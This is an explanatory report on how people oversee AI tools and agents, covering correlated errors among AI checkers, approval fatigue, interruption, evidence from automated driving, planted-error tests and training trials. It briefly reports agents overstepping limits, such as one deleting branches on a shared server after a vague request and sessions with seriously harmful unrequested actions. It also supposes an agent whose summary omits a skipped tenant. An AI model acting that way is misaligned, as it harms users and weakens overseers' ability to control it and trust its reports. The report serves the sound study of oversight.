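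So the second model would catch about 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 92% if their errors were independent. When the two agree, the chance of an error falls only from 8% to about 5%, whereas with independent errors it would fall to under 1%. Disagreement is much more useful, because when there are only two possible answers, one of the models must be wrong, and a person can check those items first.

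Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would all be marked wrong on a mislabelled pair. Difficult items could also cause it, but adjusting for difficulty, as measured by weaker models, barely changed it on this test. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that two different kinds of AI judge made correlated errors, and that paying for each vendor's higher tier didn't change this.

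Weaker models made more independent mistakes, but adding more independent checkers doesn't help if they are wrong too often. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. A majority vote of the enlarged panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of the three strongest models.

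Other strong evidence favours AI checkers. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) found that the best models' catch rate for known types of error in economics papers rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors that researchers had planted in three medical papers, compared with 27% for human reviewers in 2008. The human reviewers had not been asked to list every error, and many may have stopped at the first one that justified rejection, but a gap that large probably isn't all due to the instructions.

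These results are compatible with the evidence on shared errors, because the checking model would not tend to make the errors that a researcher plants in a paper. A catch rate on planted errors may therefore overstate how well a model finds mistakes in its own work or a similar model's. The 99% catch rate is also for papers with a single error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that models caught a smaller share when a paper had several, and that the models' stated confidence was too unreliable for deciding when a person could skip the review.

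An AI checker is therefore more useful for finding possible errors than for confirming that a document has none. The housing clerk could give a second model the full tenancy rules and the tenant's file, and ask which rules might change the memo's conclusion. If the model lists rule 15, the clerk can read that rule in a minute. If it lists none, the clerk still has to look for exceptions, because the second model may have missed the same one as the first.

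## Supervising an AI agent while it works

An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions with little prompting between them. A clerk can correct a mistake in a draft before it does any harm, but an agent may have acted on its mistake before the clerk notices it. Suppose the housing office gives an agent 40 tenants' files and asks it to work out who is behind on the rent, update the records and email reminders. By the time the clerk notices that the agent has misread the ledger, it may have changed a dozen records and emailed a dozen tenants.

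The clerk also has far more to watch. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, takes about ten actions on average for each instruction and sometimes over 100. Later actions build on earlier ones, so an agent that misreads the ledger at the start can do everything else correctly and still write to the wrong people. The clerk can start checking a memo when it is finished, but with an agent has to notice when to step in while most of the work is going well.

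### Decisions before, during and after a run

Before the agent starts, the office decides what it may access or change. The reminder job requires access to the rent ledger and to one field in each tenant's record, but not permission to delete files. This limit works even when the clerk is tired, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. It also protects against vague instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code). The agent set about deleting branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

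Whether a step needs the clerk's approval depends mainly on whether the office can undo it. If the records system keeps old versions, the clerk can restore a changed balance in a minute, but nobody can take back a sent email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in a sample of nearly a million by agents running on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the actions, and nearly half were in software development, where people can usually go back to an earlier version.

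The share of irreversible actions is higher in the housing job. If the agent takes 400 actions and 40 of them send emails, a tenth are irreversible. The office can avoid this by having the agent save its emails as drafts. The clerk can then check 40 finished drafts and doesn't have to stop the agent before it sends a bad email.

The clerk should also decide in advance what would be a reason to stop the agent, because an oddity is easy to explain away when everything else looks fine. Reasons might include the agent opening a file outside the 40, repeating a step that keeps failing, or finding three times as many people in arrears as last month. Claude Code has a rule of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it goes back to asking the user for approval if its automatic safety check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Stopping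 an agent doesn't undo what it has done, so the clerk still has to find out which tenants have received a reminder.

Afterwards the clerk needs the agent's action log as well as its summary, because the summary can leave out a tenant the agent skipped. The log may also show harmless actions that the clerk would have refused. The office can then narrow the agent's access before the next run.

### Approving every step

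Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests in an earlier count and 97% in a count published in August 2026. The company calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention, since most requests are harmless.

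Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work. A plan may be easier to judge than a single command because it shows how the steps fit together. But people also reject plans because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how carefully they read.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while the company's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

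The testers caught only 6 commands that the automatic check allowed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. If they rejected safe commands as often as ordinary users reject requests, about 3% of the time, their sensitivity would be

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) ≈ −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8.

This is only a rough guide because the 3% comes from different people. It suggests that the testers had some ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, but approved commands so readily that they rarely used it. The prevalence effect would produce the same pattern, since each session contained only one dangerous command.

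The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where mistakes could not damage anything of their own. People may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check. But users could choose between the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different work.

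Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code, which is worth more to customers if it can run for hours without interrupting them. It published the comparison to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The experiment gives the housing office a reason to ask for fewer approvals, but not to abolish them. A clerk who has to approve all 400 actions will probably start clicking by habit long before the end. The 40 emails are the steps the office can't undo, and a clerk who approves only those has more time to check each one.

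### Monitoring and interrupting

The alternative is to let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong. People move towards this method as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's autonomy study of February 2026. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work from the user's instruction until the agent stops.

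Both increases can be explained by a change in how people supervise the agent. People who approve each action can refuse a bad one when the request appears, so they rarely need to interrupt, but once they turn the requests off, they can stop a bad action only by interrupting.

But the figures don't show that experienced users catch harmful actions. A catch rate requires a count of all harmful actions, including the ones nobody noticed, which the study doesn't have. If a user missed a damaging action, that turn would look the same in the data as one where nothing went wrong.

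People also interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude sorted by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users already had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the study doesn't report how many.

Interruptions may have fallen relative to the amount of work. Anthropic's later study found about five actions per instruction in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'. If those figures applied to new and long-standing users, interruptions would drop from 1 per 100 actions for new users (5% of turns ÷ 5 actions per turn) to 0.75 for long-standing users (9% ÷ 12). This is only an illustration, because expertise in a task isn't the same as time spent with the tool, but it shows how a rate per turn can mislead.

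Anthropic acknowledges other explanations for the trend. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and the original settings pushed beginners towards approving each step. It also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. The change could be slower or different in work where checking requires as much expertise as doing the job.

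The company nevertheless argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its evidence on approval fatigue supports the case against requiring approval, but it has much less evidence that people do better when they monitor the agent and interrupt it. The experiment with 1,053 testers compared approval with an automatic check, not with a person monitoring the agent.

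An agent can also stop to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions help when the agent is unsure about the things it gets wrong. The agent in the housing office would have no reason to ask about a ledger it had confidently misread.

### What expertise adds

Anthropic's expertise study, published in June 2026, covers sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Claude used the transcript to rate each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. By this standard, an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules a program must apply and notice when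 it mishandles an unusual case.

| | Novice | More expertise |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions: verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| All sessions: at least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Sessions that ran into trouble: verified success | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Sessions that ran into trouble: abandoned | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Verified success means that an AI classifier judged that the user achieved their aim, and that the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. The comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

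Most of the benefit came from reaching an intermediate level, and working as a programmer made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. This is encouraging for the housing clerk, who knows the tenancy rules but not how the agent's code works.

The link between expertise and success may be partly circular, because AI classifiers judged both from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, which may be more likely when a session is going well for other reasons. The study also couldn't observe what happened after a session, so a session could count as a success if the agent finished the job but damaged a file that nobody looked at. The results show that knowledge of the work helps people direct an agent and recover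 from visible trouble, but not how often it helps them notice hidden harm.

### Evidence from partly automated driving

Researchers have tested passive monitoring much more thoroughly in cars. A partly automated car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Other systems let the driver look away until the car asks for help. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take back control after such a request. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car at 45 mph covers about 55 metres in 2.72 seconds. Some drivers take far longer, so a system that allows only the average time gives them too little.

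An agent that has misread a ledger gives no such alert, so a closer comparison is *silent* failure, in which the automation stops working properly without a warning. In one simulator experiment, *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, drivers took over before the end of 85.6% of the trials analysed. In some of the other trials the failure was mild, and the driver might have responded if the trial had lasted longer.

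Taking over doesn't end the danger either. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 6,206 takeovers on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the smallest time to collision (the time until impact if neither vehicle changed speed) was shorter in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. The data contain only takeovers, so they don't measure how often drivers failed to step in.

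The best-known failure happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car drove itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructed the final seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

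| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards a phone that was streaming a video |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the woman, but never identified her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent and held back from braking, partly to let the operator take control |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
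| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, which the NTSB thought was probably enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The operator's licence, experience and knowledge of the system were not factors, so a knowledge test would not have revealed the problem.

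The investigators also blamed Uber's management of its operators. About five months before the crash, the company had gone from two operators per car to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, which could have revealed phone use. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed cameras that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away.

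However, camera-based monitoring systems can count a brief glance as attention. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which uses a camera to track the driver's gaze. In the San Antonio, Texas, crash, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second in the last five, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. Each glance restarted the countdown to the next warning. For a top rating, the European safety programme Euro NCAP requires a car to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in 30, and a look at the road must last two seconds to reset the count. The San Antonio driver had already received two alerts in the 30 seconds before the crash, so another might not have prevented it.

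Clicking "approve", like a brief glance, shows that someone is present but not that they have understood anything. Reminders may also lose some of their effect. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that reminders changed drivers' behaviour, but that drivers took their hands off the wheel again sooner as they got used to the system (*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*).

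Giving the supervisor part of the work may help more. Some cars let drivers make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. Drivers of these cars were 40–48% less likely than other drivers to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in worrying situations, according to the IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. This was a survey, so it doesn't show that they monitored the road better. The housing office could try having the clerk work out a few tenants' arrears before seeing the agent's figures.

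The office can also have the agent hold every email until the clerk has read it, since an email to a tenant can usually wait until the next morning. Preventing a wrong email then doesn't depend on how quickly the clerk reacts. Uber's operator didn't have this option, because a car moving at 45 mph can't wait for someone to look up.

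## Testing whether a person can catch AI errors

An organisation that relies on people to catch an AI tool's errors needs to find out whether they can. They need to know the subject, know where the tool fails, judge their own limits accurately, and be ready to act on a doubt. The housing clerk has to know the appeal rules and which of them the tool tends to get wrong, recognise a question that only a lawyer could answer, and be willing to send a letter back without being certain that it is wrong.

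### Evidence for the four components

Subject knowledge is the factor that most clearly affects whether a person catches AI errors. Very experienced radiologists corrected more of an AI's wrong suggestions than novices did, and even experienced people miss errors outside their field. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated a biology video that put DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system being tested, also called EduPanel, detected the mistake.

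EduPanel grades teaching videos on a five-point scale, and its errors followed a pattern that a user could learn. It scored qualities that depend on the picture 0.67 points too high on average, and the others 0.24 points too high. When Dong and colleagues replaced the Gemini model with a GPT model, both average errors fell almost to zero, although the system still overrated factual accuracy. Knowledge of a tool's weak points can therefore go out of date when the developer changes the model. There is less evidence that such knowledge helps people catch errors, and it comes mainly from the small comparison in the experiment with boxes around letters.

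People judge their own performance poorly, with or without AI. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024; later retitled *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*) reports a study in which 452 people were given 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Those who used ChatGPT solved 13.3 on average and thought they had solved 17.1. Those without it solved 9.7 and thought they had solved 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four problems, even though the researchers had promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

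An overseer also needs to be less confident in wrong answers than in correct ones. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer by the same ChatGPT user, the user would have been more confident in the correct one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A person who rechecks only the answers they feel unsure about will therefore miss many of the wrong ones.

Readiness to act on a doubt is harder to measure, because someone who rejects more advice may be more perceptive or only more suspicious. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 crowd workers. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, with advice from GPT-4 that was right on 80% of the items. The advice came in four formats, with or without a written explanation and with or without highlighted words. These are the averages across the four:

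| | Tutors | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 70% | 80% |
| Right advice rejected | 18% | 11% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% |

Chen and colleagues report lower average rates of following wrong advice, 66% for tutors and 74% for crowd workers, because their averages include a round in which nobody saw any advice. The tutors over-relied less than the crowd workers in every format, though the difference could easily be due to chance in the format with only the written explanation.

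The tutors were more willing than the crowd workers to reject advice, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Most of the advice was right, so rejecting more of it made them less accurate overall. Without AI, the tutors did no better than the crowd workers, judging 70% of the items correctly compared with 71%, perhaps because everyone had first read a short guide to effective praise. The study is therefore better evidence about willingness to reject advice than about subject knowledge.

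### Self-ratings and knowledge quizzes

The easiest test is to ask people how much they know. On self-rated AI literacy scales, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the self-ratings of 288 current and trainee teachers in Taiwan on a scale of this kind with their scores on a multiple-choice test of the same broad areas. The correlations were weak, from 0.07 to 0.24.

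Teachers' ratings of their own ability to evaluate AI had a correlation of 0.10 with their test scores for judging its capabilities, which is the most relevant comparison for oversight. The self-ratings therefore accounted for about 1% of the variation in those scores. Neither measure was perfectly reliable, which lowers the correlation, but correcting for that would still leave it below 0.15. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which presents another knowledge test, cites earlier research with similar results.

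Some teachers who had studied AI literacy still overrated themselves. Of the 186 teachers who had studied it, 75 belonged to a group that rated itself slightly above average but scored average or below. No such group appeared among the 102 teachers who had not studied it. Courses may raise confidence more than knowledge, or confident teachers may be more likely to take them. However, a group with low self-ratings and low scores appeared only among teachers who had not studied the subject, so the courses may also have taught something.

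Fernandes and colleagues found that people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, though they solved no more problems than others. The correlation was about 0.2 in each of two experiments. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, went too far by concluding that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation, and people who rate themselves generously would tend to both claim more understanding and overestimate their scores. The experiments didn't test whether learning about AI makes anyone overconfident.

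A questionnaire can also give people higher scores for using AI more, rather than for skill. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) surveyed 382 undergraduates and found that those who used AI most deliberately had the lowest scores for writing outcomes. The questions were about what students had achieved with AI, so those who chose to do more of the work themselves scored lower.

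*GLAT* (2024) describes a multiple-choice quiz that tests knowledge of generative AI. Among 83 students, quiz scores predicted how well they did on learning tasks with a chatbot, while self-ratings did not. But those tasks did not measure whether students caught the chatbot's errors.

In one GLAT question, an AI tool has summarised a research paper and the test-taker must choose what to do next. The sensible answer is to compare the summary with the paper. Someone can choose that answer and still never check a summary at work, or check one and miss an error. Other questions cover technical terms such as "token", a unit of text that a model processes. Zhang and colleagues argue that for most teachers such questions may measure unfamiliarity with the terms rather than the ability to use AI well.

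| Test | What it measures | What it predicts about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated scale | How capable people think they are | Confidence, but not how well they perform with AI |
| Knowledge quiz | Facts about AI and recommended habits | Performance on learning tasks with a chatbot, in one small study |
| Planted errors | Which outputs people accept and reject | Probably performance on similar errors and material |

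### Building a test with planted errors

In a planted-error test, people check AI output that contains deliberate mistakes, and the tester records what they accept and reject. This test comes closest to an overseer's actual work, but the result depends heavily on its design.

The EduPanel study of July 2026 is a useful model for such a test. Twelve experts first rated 12 videos on ten qualities without AI. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each rating, rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could revise their own rating. Dong and colleagues had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

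Planted errors have to look like ordinary output, but the tester also has to be sure they are wrong. The researchers altered 34 scores and discarded 8, leaving 26, because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the mistake required knowledge from outside the video. Without this screening, people could have lost marks because the answer key was doubtful. The screening also meant that the test measured attention and judgement more than subject knowledge. The housing office would want its clerks to find errors that require knowledge of the rules, so it should keep such errors and have a lawyer confirm them.

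The size of the errors also affects the result. Experts caught 29% of scores that were wrong by two points, 41% of those wrong by three and 55% of those wrong by four. A tester could therefore raise catch rates by planting bigger mistakes. The office could avoid this by reusing mistakes its tool has made, found in its thorough sample checks.

The test also needs correct items, so that it can measure false alarms. EduPanel had 80. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct scores, so

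d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) ≈ −0.15 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.1.

These rates count a rating as a rejection only if it was 1 or 2, meaning clear disagreement. On average, the experts rated planted errors 2.7 and correct scores 3.9, so they often had some doubt about an error without clearly rejecting it.

The experts seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But the experts had already given their own ratings, so an expert who spotted a planted error usually had no reason to revise. A better test of readiness to act would record a decision with consequences, such as whether a clerk sends a letter or returns it.

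The share of errors is the hardest part to make realistic. About a quarter of the scores in EduPanel's analysis were planted errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) scored both over-reliance and under-reliance, and three of its five writing projects contained errors. With three errors, a person's catch rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

If 2% of the housing tool's letters contain serious errors, a test with 20 errors at that rate would need 1,000 letters. At six minutes each, a clerk would take 100 hours to check them. If 20% of the letters contained errors, the test would need 100 letters and take 10 hours, but the clerk would probably catch a larger share of the errors than at work, because people miss more errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect).

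Sensitivity (d′) should carry over to the job better than the catch rate, because when errors are rare, people mainly want more evidence before they reject something. Suppose a clerk matched the EduPanel experts in a test, but became more accepting at work and rejected only 2% of correct letters. With the same d′ of 1.1, the clerk's catch rate would fall from 44% to about 18%. An office that relied on the 44% would expect more than twice as many catches as it got.

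### How precise a score is

A catch rate based on few errors is imprecise. If a clerk catches a share p of n planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a catch rate of 44% on 20 errors, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56/20) ≈ 0.22, or plus or minus 22 percentage points. The clerk's long-run catch rate on such errors could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 66%. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors, so the office would need 80 for a margin of 11 points.

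This uncertainty also affects d′. With 20 planted errors and 80 correct letters, a d′ of 1.1 has a margin of error of about 0.7 either way. A true value of 0.5 would mean the clerk can barely tell right letters from wrong ones, while 1.8 would mean the clerk can do so fairly well.

Suppose a clerk's job depends on passing a test in which the office requires clerks to catch at least 12 of 20 errors. A clerk who catches 44% in the long run would still pass about one time in nine, and a clerk who catches 70% would fail about as often. The office could reduce both kinds of mistake by retesting people near the pass mark with new letters.

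A group's average is more precise than one person's score because it combines many people's judgements. EduPanel's 44% averages 312 judgements, from 12 experts on each of 26 errors, but it doesn't measure how well any one expert did. An office could use a short test to compare two versions of its checking screen across 50 clerks, even if the same test were too imprecise for deciding whether to license any one of them.

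### Planted errors in daily work

While airport security officers screen real bags by X-ray, a system called threat image projection inserts pre-recorded images of weapons or bombs into some of the X-ray images. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports use it to improve detection, because real threats are so rare, and to identify officers who miss too many of the inserted images.

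This avoids several problems of a separate test. Officers see the false threats while they are tired, hurried or bored, as they would a real one. Results also build up without taking people away from their work. If a housing clerk received one planted letter each working day, the office would have 80 results in about four months.

The effect on real threats is much harder to establish. An airport can count how many false images an officer catches, but it sees few real threats and may never learn of one that got through. The best evidence of a benefit comes from the laboratory experiment by Becker and colleagues, in which planted targets helped people find similar real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some projected images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. An officer might learn to recognize false images instead of threats.

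False threats measure only the catch rate, so an airport also has to track how often officers flag ordinary bags. Officers send bags they suspect for a second search, typically an explosives trace test and a hand search, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes. Since nearly all bags are harmless, the share of ordinary bags an officer sends for this search is close to the officer's false-alarm rate.

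The housing office couldn't use that shortcut as safely, because ordinary letters contain real errors more often than bags contain bombs. Someone would have to check which returned letters were actually wrong. The office would also have to keep any planted letter that a clerk approved from reaching a tenant.

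## Training people to catch AI errors: what the trials found

A planted-error test can show how well a housing clerk catches an AI tool's mistakes. To find out whether a course improves that score, researchers have to compare people who took the course with similar people who didn't. Otherwise, a good score after training may only mean that the clerk was already good. Few trials of trained AI users make this comparison.

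A useful course raises d′, the clerks' ability to tell faulty letters from sound ones, instead of only making them more suspicious. The office will also want the improvement to last, to carry over to letters the course didn't cover, and to remain after the tool's next update.

### The Lahore trials

In three trials from Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan, a team led by the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi gave doctors written cases to diagnose, and graders scored their reasoning. All the doctors had already taken a course on AI, so the trials don't show what effect the training had. In at least two of the trials, the course lasted 20 hours and included how to recognise the AI's mistakes.

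| Trial | Doctors | What one group had | What the other group had | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | 58 | GPT-4o and the usual resources | The usual resources only | +27.5 points |
| Planted errors | 44 | GPT-4o's advice, with errors in three of six cases | The same model's advice without planted errors | −14.0 points |
| Warning signal | 72 | ChatGPT-5.1's advice, with errors in three of six cases, plus two cues | The same advice without the cues | +7.6 points |

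In the access trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors averaged 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it. Both groups took about ten minutes per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. But doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases. LUMS attributes this to warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI missed.

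The planted-error trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in the summer of 2025. One group of doctors was offered ChatGPT advice with errors in three of the six cases, and the other group was offered advice without planted errors. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The group offered the flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the errors did no harm on the other three, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on the cases where the advice was wrong.

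They still scored far above the 42.6% that doctors without AI managed in the access trial. The two groups were different doctors, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the flawed advice did more good than harm.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to limit such losses. Some doctors were told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal, both based on the average judgement of three AI models from different families. The measured gain was 7.6 points, but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial can't show which cue produced it.

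The traffic light is part of the display, so a doctor who moves to a hospital without it loses the benefit. It may also work less well on ChatGPT's own mistakes than on planted ones, because other models often make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

None of the three trials had an untrained group, so none measures the effect of the course. In *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, the summary of a talk, Qazi credits the 27.5 points to "a structured AI literacy intervention", but the doctors without GPT-4o had taken the course too. The summary also describes the comparison group in the planted-error trial as unassisted, although those doctors had ChatGPT's advice without the planted errors. The newsletter AI-Rx takes the 14-point loss as proof that education can't solve the problem, but untrained doctors might have lost more.

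Comparing the access trial with the one by Goh and colleagues also gives only weak evidence about the effect of the course. In the Goh trial, GPT-4 raised the scores of US doctors, who had taken no such course, by only two points. But those doctors scored 74% without AI, so they had much less room to improve than the doctors in Pakistan, who scored 43%. The trials also differed in the version of GPT-4 and in the doctors' working conditions, and doctors were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

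A trial with four groups could settle the question by giving both trained and untrained doctors either sound or flawed advice. The course works if trained doctors lose less from the flawed advice than untrained doctors do. With 44 doctors, the planted-error trial estimated this loss to within about six points either way. Estimating how much a course reduces the loss with the same precision would take about four times as many doctors, or 176, because the difference between two losses is less certain than either loss alone, and each would be estimated from only half the doctors.

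### Courses compared with no course

The studies that do include an untrained group mostly test short lessons, often on school pupils. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 final-year Estonian pupils to read one of two texts. The training text took pupils about four minutes and explained how ChatGPT works, with examples of its mistakes and tips for using it. The control text was only a general introduction and took under a minute.

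The pupils then received ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each one. Their error rates give the following results:

| | Training text (19 pupils) | Control text (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | 51% | 44% |
| Right answers rejected (false-alarm rate) | 37% | 19% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The text made pupils reject more answers, but most of the extra rejections were of right answers. The rise in these false alarms was statistically clear, but the rise in wrong answers caught was not. The fall in d′, a measure of how well pupils told right answers from wrong ones, could easily be due to chance with so few pupils, but nothing here suggests that the text improved this ability.

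In the earlier housing office example, the same changes from training would lose the office more than £1 per letter, before the cost of the course. There, 2% of letters contain a serious error that costs £500, and redoing a correct letter costs £10. A catch rate 7 percentage points higher would prevent 0.02 × 0.07 × £500 = 70p of loss per letter, but a false-alarm rate 18 points higher would add 0.98 × 0.18 × £10, or about £1.76.

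When pupils rejected a wrong answer, they then picked the right one from four options only 32% of the time, not much better than guessing. Pupils who had read the training text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not clearly better informed about its limits, which the text also covered.

Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments with better results. In one, a short warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In another, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which implies a higher d′. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a chatbot differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. The warning about unfamiliar data also specified where to expect errors, unlike general advice to be careful.

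Pupils may gain more from practice than from reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a French school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how chatbots produce answers and make mistakes, then worked in small groups. They predicted whether a prompt (the instruction given to a chatbot) would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later, 76 workshop pupils and 40 others used a chatbot to solve six science problems.

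Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and nobody told the pupils that three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Workshop pupils rejected 48.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 33.3% for the other pupils, and 25.6% of the good prompts, compared with 20.8%. Most of the extra rejections were therefore of incomplete prompts, unlike in the Estonian experiment. Clerc and colleagues estimated d′, a measure of how well pupils told incomplete prompts from good ones, at 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

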